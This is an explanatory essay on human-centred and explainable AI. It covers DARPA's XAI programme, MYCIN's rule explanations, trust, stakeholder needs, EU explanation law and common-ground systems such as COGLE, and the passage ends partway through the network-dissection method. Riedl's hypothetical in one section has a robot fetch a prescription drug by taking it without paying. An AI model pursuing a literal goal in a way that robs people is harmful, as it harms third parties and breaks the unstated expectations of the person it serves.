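# Human-centred AI as a design goal: making models that people share, understand and trust

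## What DARPA's Explainable AI programme set out to do

In human-centred AI, designers judge a system by what people can do with it as well as by its accuracy. One part of this work is explainable AI (XAI), which can give people its reasons, its strengths and weaknesses, and a sense of how it will behave. From 2017 to 2021, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, ran an Explainable AI programme. It aimed to create AI systems whose learned models and decisions end users could understand and appropriately trust. End users are people who depend on a system's recommendations, decisions or actions to do a task.

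DARPA had two such people in mind. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the programme, describes an intelligence analyst who works with an algorithm that searches large amounts of video, images and other records and flags items of interest. The analyst decides which flags to pursue and which to report as evidence. Some are false alarms. The algorithm may also become less accurate as conditions change from those in its training data, and the analyst has to notice when this happens. Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for prospective bidders by the programme's manager, gives "Two trucks performing a loading activity" as an example of a flag. From that line alone, the analyst cannot tell whether the model detected people carrying crates or just two trucks close together.

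The other user is an operator who tests a new autonomous vehicle and reviews its past missions to decide when to send it out and on which missions. Conditions in the field often differ from the design specifications, and there will be chances to use the vehicle in ways its designers never considered. Unlike the analyst, who judges an item on the screen, the operator has to judge how the vehicle will behave in future, so an explanation of one left turn is useful only if it also helps explain turns in general.

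### How a model learns, and why people cannot read it

To teach a computer to recognise trucks through machine learning, a programmer supplies training data, such as thousands of labelled images, and a model with many adjustable numbers, rather than writing rules for what a truck looks like. A learning procedure compares the model's output with the correct label, adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the model does well. The final numbers are the learned model. An autonomous vehicle can learn similarly through reinforcement learning. It tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and the procedure makes the actions that earn a reward more likely. The result is a policy, which assigns an action to each situation.

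The most successful models of this kind are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple computing units. In a progress update, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Gunning (2017) sketches the layers of an image classifier. Units in the first layer respond to simple shapes, units in the next to more complex structures, and units in the last to abstract concepts. The classifier then produces an output such as "This is a cat", with a probability of 0.93.

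People who can see every number in the network still learn little about how it works, because nobody chose the numbers for a reason, the network spreads its work across a huge quantity of them, and few match anything a person would recognise, such as a whisker or a wheel. To its users, the network is a black-box model, meaning they can see what goes in and what comes out but cannot follow the workings in between.

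### What earlier systems could explain

DARPA attributes this problem partly to AI's success, because earlier, less capable programs reasoned with symbols that people could more or less read. The best-known example is MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on infections and antibiotics. MYCIN held several hundred rules from medical experts. One states that if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory stain) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*.

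*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN explained its reasoning. Its builders composed every rule from a library of 60 basic functions and gave each function an English template, so the program could translate any rule into a readable sentence. It also kept a "history tree", a record of each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and whether they had succeeded. If MYCIN asked whether a patient had caught an infection in hospital, the doctor could type WHY, and the program would print the rule it was trying to apply, with the conditions it had already established and the one still open. Typing WHY again showed the larger goal that the rule served, while HOW showed the grounds for a particular fact. In one sample session, the user asks how MYCIN knew that the organism was gram-negative, and the program replies that the user had said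 so in answer to question 11.

MYCIN's explanations accurately recorded what the program had done, which a modern developer might envy, but they left people unsatisfied. The problem became clear when William Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules, using a tutoring program called GUIDON. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* discusses a rule that forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight, because the drug settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. The rule base did not include this reason. MYCIN could print the rule for a student, but it could not explain why the rule was right or when a doctor might sensibly break it.

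The order of MYCIN's questions was just as hard to explain. The program tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was simply the order in which people had entered them. A student who asked why MYCIN had considered one hypothesis before another was looking for a diagnostic strategy, but often there was none. In other cases the experts did have a strategy, but they had expressed it only through the order of the conditions within a rule. Clancey also found that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct.

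The programme's own psychologists reviewed this history in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019). They cite a MYCIN rule under which an infection may be fungal if the patient lives in California's San Joaquin Valley. MYCIN contains nothing about how living there leads to a fungal infection. They call the underlying mistake the "recap as explanation" myth, William Swartout and Johanna Moore's term for the belief that replaying a program's steps amounts to explaining them. The mistake mattered to doctors. One ranking of fifteen desirable abilities in a diagnostic system put explaining decisions to physicians first and never making an incorrect diagnosis fourteenth.

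Weak explanations were only part of MYCIN's problem. Mueller and colleagues also record that the wards had no terminals, someone had to enter all the patient data by hand, and a consultation took twenty minutes.

MYCIN's successors tried to give better explanations. Swartout's XPLAIN drew on background medical knowledge to justify its recommendations. Clancey's NEOMYCIN set out the diagnostic procedure and the causal relations between disorders separately from the individual rules. Other systems kept a model of the user to avoid repeating what the person already knew. Expert systems then lost favour, and research on explanation shrank with them for roughly two decades, a period Mueller and colleagues call the "Explainability Winter". They warn the new generation of researchers that with neural networks it may be difficult to produce even the kind of explanation that people had found inadequate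 in the early 1980s.

### The goal and the six questions

DARPA's call, issued on 10 August 2016, asked for new or modified machine learning techniques that would produce explainable models. Combined with good explanation techniques, these models were to "enable end users to understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. An operator manages a vehicle, for example, by deciding what to delegate to it, and understanding and trust help the operator make that decision.

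In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), Gunning and Aha give the agency's definition of explainable AI as a system that can explain its rationale to a human user, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how it will behave in the future. A system that gives a reason for each output but leaves its user with no idea where it tends to go wrong meets only the first condition. The agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it meant to make systems understandable through effective explanations, and because the researchers were interested in the psychology of explaining. On this view, inspecting the model alone cannot settle whether a system is explainable, because that also depends on whether someone learns from the explanation.

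Gunning turned the goal into six questions that a user with a task would ask a system. The right-hand column applies them to the analyst and the operator.

| The user's question | What a good answer would provide |
|---|---|
| Why did the system do that? | The analyst sees what in the footage led to the flag. |
| Why did it not do something else? | The analyst sees why the model chose "loading" over, say, "parking". |
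| When does it succeed? | The operator knows which terrain and weather suit the vehicle. |
| When does it fail? | The operator knows which conditions to keep it away from. |
| When can I trust it? | Either user can tell which outputs to act on and which to check. |
| How do I correct an error? | Either user can trace a mistake to its source and do something about it. |

Answers to the two "why" questions each explain a single output, and even many of them do not necessarily show when the model as a whole succeeds or fails. An analyst might read sound explanations of fifty correct flags and learn nothing about the footage on which the model fails.

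DARPA wanted users to know why a system had erred, but it treated the ability to correct the error as optional. The briefing slides attach a "perhaps" to correction and list it among the measures as "extra credit". DARPA's reason was that correcting mistakes was beyond most machine learning techniques of the time.

### How DARPA organised the work

The call split the task into three research problems. One was the explainable model, for which DARPA sketched three strategies, ranging from changes inside neural networks to simpler models that approximate them from outside. Another was the explanation interface, the part of a system that presents explanations and lets the user question them. DARPA wanted users to be able to explore an explanation in more detail through dialogue, and it cited an interface that other researchers had built for a very simple text classifier as a starting point. The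 third problem was psychological and concerned what a person needs from an explanation for it to work.

Each developer team had to build a model and an interface as one system. DARPA expected breakthroughs to come from the right combination of machine learning and human-computer interaction, and it wanted the two research communities to talk to each other, so Gunning asked every team to include a group from each discipline. He expected eight to twelve teams, each costing roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year, and DARPA chose eleven.

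Their test problems came from two areas, one for each of the two users. In data analytics, a model learns from labelled examples to classify events in video, images, text and other data. In autonomy, a model learns a policy for a simulated vehicle or agent, mostly through reinforcement learning. DARPA wanted explanations of the higher-level decisions that matter to an operator and had little interest in low-level motor control.

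| Problem area | Developer teams | Examples of early test problems |
|---|---|---|
| Both | University of California, Berkeley; Charles River Analytics; University of California, Los Angeles | Simulated driving, the game StarCraft II, pedestrian detection, networks of video cameras |
| Autonomy only | Oregon State University; Palo Alto Research Center (PARC); Carnegie Mellon University | Strategy games, simulated drone flights, mobile service robots |
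| Data analytics only | SRI International; Raytheon BBN Technologies; University of Texas at Dallas; Texas A&M University; Rutgers University | Questions about images and films, activities in cooking videos, social media posts |

A twelfth team, led by the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, studied the psychology of explanation. It included researchers from Michigan Technological University and the company MacroCognition. DARPA asked the team to summarise existing theories of explanation, then develop a computational model that could predict how well an explanation would work, and to advise the other teams throughout. The US Naval Research Laboratory served as evaluator so that the developers would not be the only judges of their own systems.

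Work began in May 2017 on a four-year schedule. In Phase 1, which lasted 18 months, the teams demonstrated their systems on problems they chose themselves, with a first round of evaluations in autumn 2018. Phase 2 was to last 30 months. The original plan, which later changed, was for the teams to work on common problems set by the evaluator during this phase and deliver their software at the end.

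### From explanation to trust

IHMC drew up a model of how explanations lead to appropriate trust, and the evaluator used it to test the teams' systems. In this model, the user receives an explanation along with the system's output. The explanation revises the user's mental model, which is the user's own understanding of how the system works and is used to predict what it will do. A better mental model improves the performance of the user and the system on their joint task. Through this experience, the user's initial trust or mistrust gives way to appropriate trust, and the user puts the system to appropriate use.

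Trust is how far a person believes that the system will do its job, while reliance is acting on its output. People can rely on a system they don't trust, as when an analyst with no faith in the algorithm reports its flags anyway because the shift is about to end. Trust is appropriate when it is high where the system is reliable and low where it is not. An explanation that lowers trust may therefore be a complete success, for example if it leads the operator to keep the vehicle at home in fog.

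Each step in the chain is an empirical claim that can fail separately. MYCIN's traces show how an accurate explanation can leave the user's mental model much as it was. A better mental model may not improve performance either, because reading explanations takes time and what an analyst learns about the model may have no bearing on which flags are false. Gunning and Aha allow that the system's recommendations and the user's mental model may raise or lower task performance. In its call, DARPA also expected a system's decisions and explanations to contribute "positively or negatively" to the user's work. Good performance may also fail to produce appropriate trust, since an operator who has seen ten good runs in daylight may well overestimate how the system will perform at night.

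An explanation can also raise trust without improving understanding, which is probably the biggest hazard in the scheme. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a system that justifies its advice by stating that the best physicians in the country supplied its knowledge. That may win users over without informing them of the system's limits. They also cite research in which explanations persuaded users to adopt a system's recommendations, though the users were not necessarily satisfied with their decisions afterwards. A developer who measured only whether people liked an explanation or followed the advice could mistake such persuasion for success.

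In IHMC's model, each stage has its own test: explanation quality, user satisfaction, understanding, and performance. Gunning and Aha concede that it would be convenient to measure explainability automatically, from the AI model alone, but they insist on experiments with people, including comparisons between users who see explanations and users who do the same task without them.

Mueller and colleagues found no comprehensive psychological theory of explanation that made strong predictions. They found a long list of hypotheses, many with experimental support, but most of the experiments had used college students working on simplified problems, or schoolchildren. Those conditions are very different from an experienced analyst's work with a neural network.

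The chain involves one person working with one system. DARPA likewise stated its goal in terms of end users, without mentioning communities that share a model or the people who appear in the analyst's footage.

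## Deciding whose understanding and trust count

When a bank scores loan applications by computer, DARPA's idea of an end user includes the loan officer who reads the score but not the applicant. The applicant never sees or uses the system, yet may fail to buy a home because of it. This makes the applicant an affected person, someone a system helps make decisions about, whether or not they ever use it. The developers, the manager who answers for the model's losses and the regulator who may ask to inspect it also have a stake. Any of these people could be the "human" in human-centred AI, and writers on the subject have put different ones at the centre. A designer who doesn't choose among them will probably end up serving whoever is easiest to reach, often another developer.

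### Users, workers and the design process

DARPA's version of the goal is narrow, with one user and one task. This makes it comparatively easy to test, since the evaluator knows whom to recruit and what to measure.

Robert Hoffman, a psychologist on the programme's IHMC team, had long argued for a wider view, which he calls human-centred computing. Designers study how people do the work before building anything, and they treat the worker, the machine and the setting as one system, a principle he and his colleagues named the "triples rule". By that rule, MYCIN's slow consultations and lack of terminals were design faults as serious as its weak explanations. A loan system would have to suit an officer with a queue at the counter, a monthly lending target and a manager who queries every override.

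The international standard on human-centred design, ISO 9241-210, sets out a process for design teams. The team describes the users, their tasks and their surroundings, derives requirements from that description, produces a design, tests it with users, and repeats these steps until the design meets the requirements. Users take part throughout. The standard uses "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because systems also affect people who do not use them. However, it covers all interactive systems and does not specify how well people must understand a learned model. A team that leaves this out of its requirements can follow the whole process and still deliver a score that no loan officer can interpret.

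### The operator who keeps control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, is mainly concerned with who is in charge of the machine. He starts from a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. It runs from level 1, where people do everything without the computer's help, to level 10, where the computer decides everything and ignores the human. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. Shneiderman proposes measuring the two separately, with automation on one axis and human control on the other, so that a designer can aim for a high level of both. He illustrates the four combinations with devices that give pain relief to hospital patients.

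| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose. A lock prevents another dose for six to ten minutes and limits the total. | The patient squeezes a trigger, and sensors and machine learning set a safe dose. The patient can find out why the device limits the drug, and hospital staff monitor hundreds of devices from a control centre. |
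| Low human control | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine. | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors, none of which measure how much pain the patient feels. |

Shneiderman usually prefers designs that combine high human control with high automation, but he allows exceptions. Airbags need full automation because they have to inflate before anyone could approve it, and piano playing needs full human control because people want to do it themselves. He also warns against too much automation and too much human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic flight-control system depended on a single sensor, the manual did not describe it, and pilots had not been trained to override it. Too much human control can also kill, which is why some cars won't start until the driver passes a breath test.

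This version requires that operators can see what the machine is doing, foresee what it will do next, and change or reverse it. An override button alone is not enough, because a loan officer who is allowed to overrule a score but doesn't know when to do so has little control.

The weak point is that, as Shneiderman acknowledges, researchers still need objective measures of control and autonomy for different tasks. Until those exist, a company can place its own product in the top right corner of the diagram and nobody can prove it wrong. It is also unclear who the operator is in the pain-relief example, since the patient holds the trigger while the hospital sets the limits.

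Shneiderman notes that people trust some systems that do not deserve it, and he does not leave trust to the operator alone. He wants independent bodies such as auditors, insurers, professional associations and government agencies to review how companies design and run their systems. Most lift passengers have never inspected the brakes, but they are right to get in because someone else has. An applicant who will never see the scoring model may be able to trust it only in this second-hand way.

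### People whom the system must understand

Riedl (2019), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, argues that people need help to understand AI systems and that the systems need some understanding of what people want and take for granted. Suppose someone who is ill asks a robot to fetch a prescription drug from the pharmacy as quickly as possible. The robot minimises time and cost by going behind the counter, taking the drug and returning without paying, which is robbery. The sick person did not mention paying because a human messenger would not need to be told.

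Brent Harrison and Riedl trained an agent on written stories. Most stories about fetching medicine include payment, so the agent learned to prefer paying, although nobody had told it what stealing was. A designer who uses this method has to decide whose stories to include. Riedl defines common sense as knowledge that people of the same society and culture share, and one of his examples is that cars drive on the right, but in London they drive on the left. A system that has learned one group's habits may misread another's. A lending system, for example, could treat an applicant who keeps savings with relatives as someone with no savings.

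Riedl, by contrast, thinks that people without technical training want a remedy, a way to correct a failure or seek compensation for it, and rarely want details of the model's inner workings. To choose a remedy, they need to know roughly what went wrong, such as a faulty sensor or biased training data. Sometimes the explanation is itself the remedy, because it corrects a mistaken expectation. Of the versions so far, this one suits the rejected applicant best.

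Riedl also reports that explanations in the style of a human player made people feel more trust in an autonomous agent and more rapport and comfort with it, though these feelings don't show that their trust was appropriate. A separate neural network generated the explanations by imitating what people said when they did the same task.

### Groups that answer to one another

A year later, in *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Riedl and his colleague Upol Ehsan asked whether one person and one machine were the right unit to consider (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020). They argued that the question implicit in explainable AI is "explainable to whom?" An engineer working on a self-driving car and a passenger in it may need different explanations of the same turn.

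Ehsan and Riedl studied explanations of an agent playing *Frogger*, a video game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. They trained a network on more than 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 players so that it could put the agent's moves into words, then asked other people to judge the results. Viewers with technical knowledge of computing differed noticeably from the rest in how well they understood the explanations and how much confidence they had in the agent. Ehsan and Riedl treat this as a hint from their qualitative analysis and propose a proper comparison between groups. The finding is therefore only a reason to check for such differences in a new system.

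Most people who use AI for serious decisions work in organisations. Ehsan and Riedl describe an engineer who buys computing capacity for a company's online services. Buying too little may crash the services, and buying too much wastes money. An AI system recommends how much to buy and supports this with data on past usage. The engineer still has to answer to everyone whose work depends on the purchase, and may want to know whether those people agree with the recommendation before following it.

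In The Gradient's *Towards Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan describes a technology company that had built a system to help security analysts find network ports that someone had opened in a firewall and forgotten to close. The system was accurate and explained its recommendations, yet the analysts hardly used it. The company assumed that the system needed better explanations and hired Ehsan to produce them. He interviewed and observed the analysts and found that they ignored the system's advice because they would be blamed if it was wrong and had no legitimate way to contest it.

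The analysts asked to see what their colleagues had done with similar recommendations, and when and why. Ehsan calls this "social transparency". He writes that use of the system rose sharply after the company added a version of it. He gives no figures and is describing the success of his own idea, so the case doesn't establish how large the effect was or whether it would recur elsewhere. More use is also not necessarily better use. A record of colleagues' decisions can point an analyst to a known exception, but it can also spread one person's mistake through the team. The case does show that an explanation can leave out what users most want to know. The analysts had been told why the system recommended closing a port, but they wanted to know what would happen to them if they agreed.

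### Citizens with rights

*What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (Guest, 2025) quotes a 2019 European Union document that explains "human-centric" AI in terms of fundamental rights and human dignity. This explanation centres on citizens, who may have no contact with the system and no skill in using it.

DARPA wanted explanations because they might improve the joint performance of a user and a system, so a developer who found no improvement could reasonably leave them out. But a rejected applicant's right to a reason does not depend on whether giving one makes the bank more efficient. Rights are less useful for guiding design, because an engineer cannot work out what to put on the screen from a principle like "respect dignity".

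### Whether the term is too loose to guide design

*What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?* (Pyae, 2025) collected 81 definitions of human-centred AI and found no consensus. Pyae extracted 78 attributes from them, cut these to 26 with the help of fifteen experts, and asked 120 people, many of them working in industry, to rate the importance of each from 1 to 7. "Human values" scored highest, with an average of 5.91. "Human control" scored 5.38, with some of the widest disagreement in the survey. "Stakeholder engagement", which means involving users, developers and communities in design, scored 5.07, in the lowest of Pyae's four tiers, so the respondents apparently thought it less important to ask people what they value.

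The hierarchy that Pyae presents as a guide for developers is rather flat. The top attribute scored only about one point higher than the bottom one, "human emotions" at 4.82, and on most attributes the standard deviation, a measure of how much respondents' ratings varied, was larger than that. The attributes also overlap. Pyae's definition of human values includes transparency and privacy, while human needs include trust and ethics. Because every attribute is rated as fairly important, the list would give little help to a team that had to drop something from its plans. Pyae also notes that end users and policymakers were under-represented, so the ranking mostly reflects the priorities of people who build AI.

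Guest makes a different objection, that the label "human-centred" cannot distinguish a good system from a bad one. Guest defines AI as any relationship in which a device appears to take over some of people's mental work, which includes the abacus and the alarm clock. By this definition, all AI involves humans, as users, as models to imitate, or as workers behind the scenes, so putting people at the centre "cannot be any other way". Guest would ask whether the relationship enhances people's abilities, replaces some mental work without much effect on skill, or displaces people and leaves them less skilled.

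The calculator example shows why this question is useful. An adult who can already add saves time and loses little by using a calculator, but a child who uses one instead of learning to add is worse off. The device is the same in both cases, so inspecting it could not reveal the difference. Guest is less careful about recent systems, classing language models used for essays, image generators and companion chatbots as harmful in every case. This fits poorly with the calculator example, where the effect depended on who used the device and what they already knew.

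Guest also points to people the other versions leave out, such as the poorly paid workers who label training data and refine chatbot output. The system would not work without these workers, but they are neither end users nor affected persons in the sense used here.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) summarises several recent reviews that offer some replies to the charge that the term is too loose. Capel and Brereton examined more than 250 studies and sorted the work into four areas: explainable AI, human-centred design and evaluation, teams of people and AI, and ethics. On this reading, the term covers a group of related research fields and can be useful without a single definition. Schmager and colleagues separate the purposes of a system from the values it should respect and the properties it should have, which at least stops people from arguing about a purpose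 as though it were a property.

Desolda and colleagues offer the most practical reply. Their definition calls for AI systems that are useful and usable for specified users with specified goals in their own context of use, and it requires developers to involve users in design and evaluation. Anyone who applies the definition must therefore say who the users are, what they need to do and in what context. For a loan system, the claim that branch officers can spot doubtful scores within five minutes is easier to test than the claim that the system is human-centred.

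Xu, who has proposed several frameworks for human-centred AI, argues that the various accounts of it share a common core, in which AI serves people and remains under their control. Xu also admits that most guidelines are too abstract to apply, that some principles overlap, and that others conflict, as when a more explainable model performs less well. The critics are right about the term itself, which does little for a designer until someone has named the people concerned and written down what each of them needs.

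### Why one explanation cannot serve everyone

DARPA's programme later looked beyond the end user, who might be an analyst, an operator or a judge. In a 2019 article in *Science Robotics*, Gunning and colleagues added developers and test operators, who look for ways to improve a system, and policymakers, who want to assess whether it is fair. They expected each group to prefer a different type of explanation. Regulators should be included too, because they ask much the same questions as policymakers and can order changes.

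These groups differ in their technical knowledge and in the decisions they face. A developer can use a chart of the model's errors across fifty variables, while a rejected applicant needs to know that the bank recorded the wrong salary. A regulator could read ten thousand clear rejection letters without noticing that the model treats two neighbourhoods differently, because that pattern appears only when someone compares the decisions as a group.

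Writing one very full explanation for everyone saves the author work, but readers must then find what they need in it, which is hardest for those with the least time and training. A full explanation may also harm somebody. If it reveals how the bank detects fraud, it will help fraudsters, and if it quotes the records of similar customers, it will expose their finances to a stranger.

Some standards bodies have reached the same conclusion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published four principles of explainable AI in 2021, including that an explanation should be meaningful to the person who receives it. IEEE, the engineers' association, went further in IEEE 7001, its standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, which sets separate levels of transparency for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. The same system can therefore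 score well for an investigator and badly for a bystander.

### From a list of people to requirements

A design team can start by listing everyone who uses, oversees or is affected by the system. Organisation charts help identify the people who use or oversee it, but are nearly useless for finding those it affects. In lending, affected people include an applicant's partner or guarantor, and people who never apply because they expect a refusal. If the bank pays outside workers to label or check data, they belong on the list too.

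For each group, the team writes down the decision its members have to make, the question they need answered to make it, and how much time they have. This often shows that a planned explanation has no purpose. If people cannot contest the bank's decision, correct their records or apply elsewhere, they can do little with an explanation, and the bank should first give them a way to act.

The team then states a requirement that it can test. "The model must be transparent to customers" is not testable, because nobody has agreed what would count as failure. Shneiderman criticises principles of this kind in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, and argues that software engineers need specific guidelines, clear examples and assessment criteria to know when they have done a good job. The table gives example requirements for a bank's loan-scoring system. The numbers are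 illustrative, and a bank would have to set its own based on the consequences of mistakes.

| Person | Decision | Question | Time | Requirement that can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer | Accept the score or refer the application to a specialist | Is this a case the model tends to get wrong? | Five minutes | In a trial with 40 past applications, officers refer at least 8 of the 10 wrong scores and at most 6 of the 30 correct ones. |
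| Applicant | Correct the record, contest the refusal or apply elsewhere | What counted against me, and what would have changed the result? | Half an hour with a letter | Nine in ten test readers can name the main reason and find an error planted in the record. |
| Risk manager | Keep the model in use, restrict it or withdraw it | For which applicants has it become less accurate? | One day a month | The manager detects a planted fall in accuracy for one group at the next monthly review. |
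| Developer | Change the data or the model | What produced these errors? | Several days | Developers trace four of five planted faults to their source within two days. |
| Regulator | Approve the bank's practice or order changes | Does the model treat similar people alike? | Several weeks | An outside examiner can reproduce 20 past scores from the bank's records alone. |

The loan officer's requirement has two parts because an officer could catch all ten wrong scores just by referring every application. The bank would then have paid for a model it doesn't use.

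A team may be unable to meet all the requirements at once. For example, a model with more variables may be more accurate for the risk manager but harder to summarise in the applicant's letter. The procedure does not resolve such conflicts, but it requires the team to state whose requirement will not be met. It makes sense to be most reluctant to cut the applicant's requirement, because the applicant, unlike officers and managers, usually cannot complain to the people who run the project.

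The entries change considerably in medicine. Ehsan and Riedl describe a US hospital where an AI system sorts the list of scans that radiologists have to read. A bad ordering may delay a report or leave an emergency patient waiting. The radiologist has perhaps a few seconds to decide whether to follow the list, so the useful question is whether anything about this scan should move it up. The patient may be unconscious and unable to use an explanation at that moment, so the people who monitor the system have to protect them. The patient or a relative may want an explanation weeks later. Ehsan and Riedl also ask whether explanations should always encourage radiologists to accept the order or should sometimes make them doubt it. A team that sets "radiologists follow the list" as its requirement has already decided that explanations should always encourage acceptance, which is probably a bad choice.

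### What European law already requires

European Union law partly determines the applicant's row in the table. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice clarified this right in case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances too weak.

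The Court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to produce the result from their personal data. A company cannot meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. It may be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the disputed material to the authority or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

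This GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A bank cannot necessarily avoid it by having an officer sign the decision letter. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court ruled that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. If the officer really weighs the score against other evidence, the right probably does not apply.

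The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness and those that sort emergency patients. Three of its articles concern different people:

- Article 13 protects the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider must design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy, limits and known risks.
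- Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it.
- Article 86 gives affected persons a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that seriously affect them, even if a human made the final choice, but only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

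None of these articles sets a minimum level of understanding, so a bank that wants to know whether its letters can be understood still needs a requirement like the one in the table.

The duties on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July and postponed them. Articles 13 and 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to credit scoring and the Act's other listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It is outside the chapter that contains the postponed duties but depends on that chapter's definition of a high-risk system, so an applicant who invoked it before December 2027 could expect a dispute over whether it applied yet. For now, a rejected applicant has a stronger case under the GDPR, and a bank that wants the information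 described in Article 13 should ask for it in its contract with the supplier.

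## Agreeing on terms that people and model share

A bank can only tell a rejected applicant in plain words what counted against her if those words describe something the scoring model uses. The applicant thinks about her steady job and her bad luck last winter, while the model uses hundreds of numbers, one of which may blend her postcode with the age of her oldest account. Someone has to connect her terms to those numbers before she can understand an explanation.

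A person and a model share terms when both use the same concepts, so that an analyst and a classifier apply "loading activity" to roughly the same scenes. "Shared" can also have a social meaning, that members of a community hold a common account of a model and have a say in how it works. Either kind of sharing can occur without the other. For example, a group of loan officers may all misunderstand a model in the same way, or a model may use their categories even though nobody consulted them. Sharing was not part of DARPA's stated goal, but several of its teams looked for common concepts as a means to understanding. One of the best-documented attempts to give a community a say comes from Wikipedia.

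### Common ground

Common ground consists of the terms and assumptions that two parties share and know that they share. Psychologists, especially Herbert Clark, developed the idea to explain how conversation works. Both parties need to know that they share a term. If a pilot isn't sure that the controller knows which ridge she means by "the ridge", she has to describe it, even if the controller already knows.

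People get common ground from their training, from working together and from looking at the same scene. They also repair it constantly, as when a listener frowns and the speaker tries another word. MYCIN had only one English template for each function, so it could not rephrase anything for a puzzled doctor.

In *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021) set out what DARPA's psychology team had concluded by the end of the programme. They argue that explaining is a process in which two parties reach common ground, so no sentence or picture is an explanation in itself.

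The team led by the defence contractor Raytheon BBN reached a similar view after three and a half years of building explanations. In *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium*, Ferguson, Batra and colleagues (2021) recall that most teams began by displaying how a model worked. Many then adapted the display to what the user needed, and in the final year some tried to have the system and the user maintain a common context. Ferguson and colleagues suspect that maintaining this context is why good explanations win trust, because the user begins to believe that the system is "taking responsibility" for being understood, as people do for one another. But a program that merely keeps a conversation going smoothly could create the same impression.

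### Settling terms with the users of a drone

PARC's team named its system COGLE, short for Common Ground Learning and Explanation. COGLE explains the behaviour of a simulated drone whose policy comes from reinforcement learning. When PARC won the contract, the trade publication Printed Electronics Now (2017) described the key idea as establishing common ground between the concepts people use and the capabilities a machine has learned.

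In the design Gunning and Aha describe, COGLE and its users agree on the terms for explanations and their meanings. PARC planned to alternate learning and explaining so that the vocabulary could develop along with the policy. Neural networks form abstractions from the drone's states and actions, a middle layer connects these abstractions to symbols people can use, and an interface presents the result. One interface shows the mission on a map and explains each segment of the flight path separately. The segments matter because a policy picks an action at every moment, whereas a pilot thinks in units like "getting over the ridge".

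*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), a review of the field, notes that COGLE's vocabulary mixes human and machine terms. It connects this with an earlier requirement from Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues that anyone who wants explanations in human terms must list those terms and give the system examples to learn them from. Both tasks take a lot of work. Whoever writes the list also decides whose terms count. Someone must then label each flight that "took a needless risk near terrain", and two experienced pilots may well disagree about which flights did.

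*Explaining autonomous drones* (Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli, 2021) describes a user study of COGLE. Participants chose which of two AI-controlled drones was better for each mission to deliver supplies to field units in simulated mountains. After choosing, they received a narrative that compared what each drone did and explained it in terms of the drones' competencies, which the team had established through counterfactual experiments. A map showed where the risks were. The team tested whether people would learn to pick the better drone by themselves, and found that the explanations had only a small effect. Participants did not learn to weigh the many factors in a complex mission as well as the AI pilots did.

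The vocabulary was probably not the problem. Words like "obstacle" and "risk" are easy to understand, but the missions required people to combine several such factors, and people can share a word for each factor without knowing how to trade them off. Stefik and colleagues came to think that people would benefit more from explanations given before the decision.

### Matching single neurons to words

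Raytheon BBN's system, EQUAS, answers questions about images. Its team started by looking inside trained networks for units, also called neurons, that already corresponded to a word, rather than by negotiating terms with users. Gunning and Aha give an example of the explanations the team hoped to produce: "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". This explanation can reflect how the system reached its answer only if something inside the network stands for wheels.

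The method for finding such units is network dissection, which members of the team at MIT introduced with others in Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), *Network Dissection*. A longer account, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, gives the procedure in full:

1. The researchers merge several image collections into one with labels for 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels. A pixel on the leg of a black cat counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".
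2. They run every image through the finished network and record how strongly each unit responds at each place in the image. The network needs no further training.
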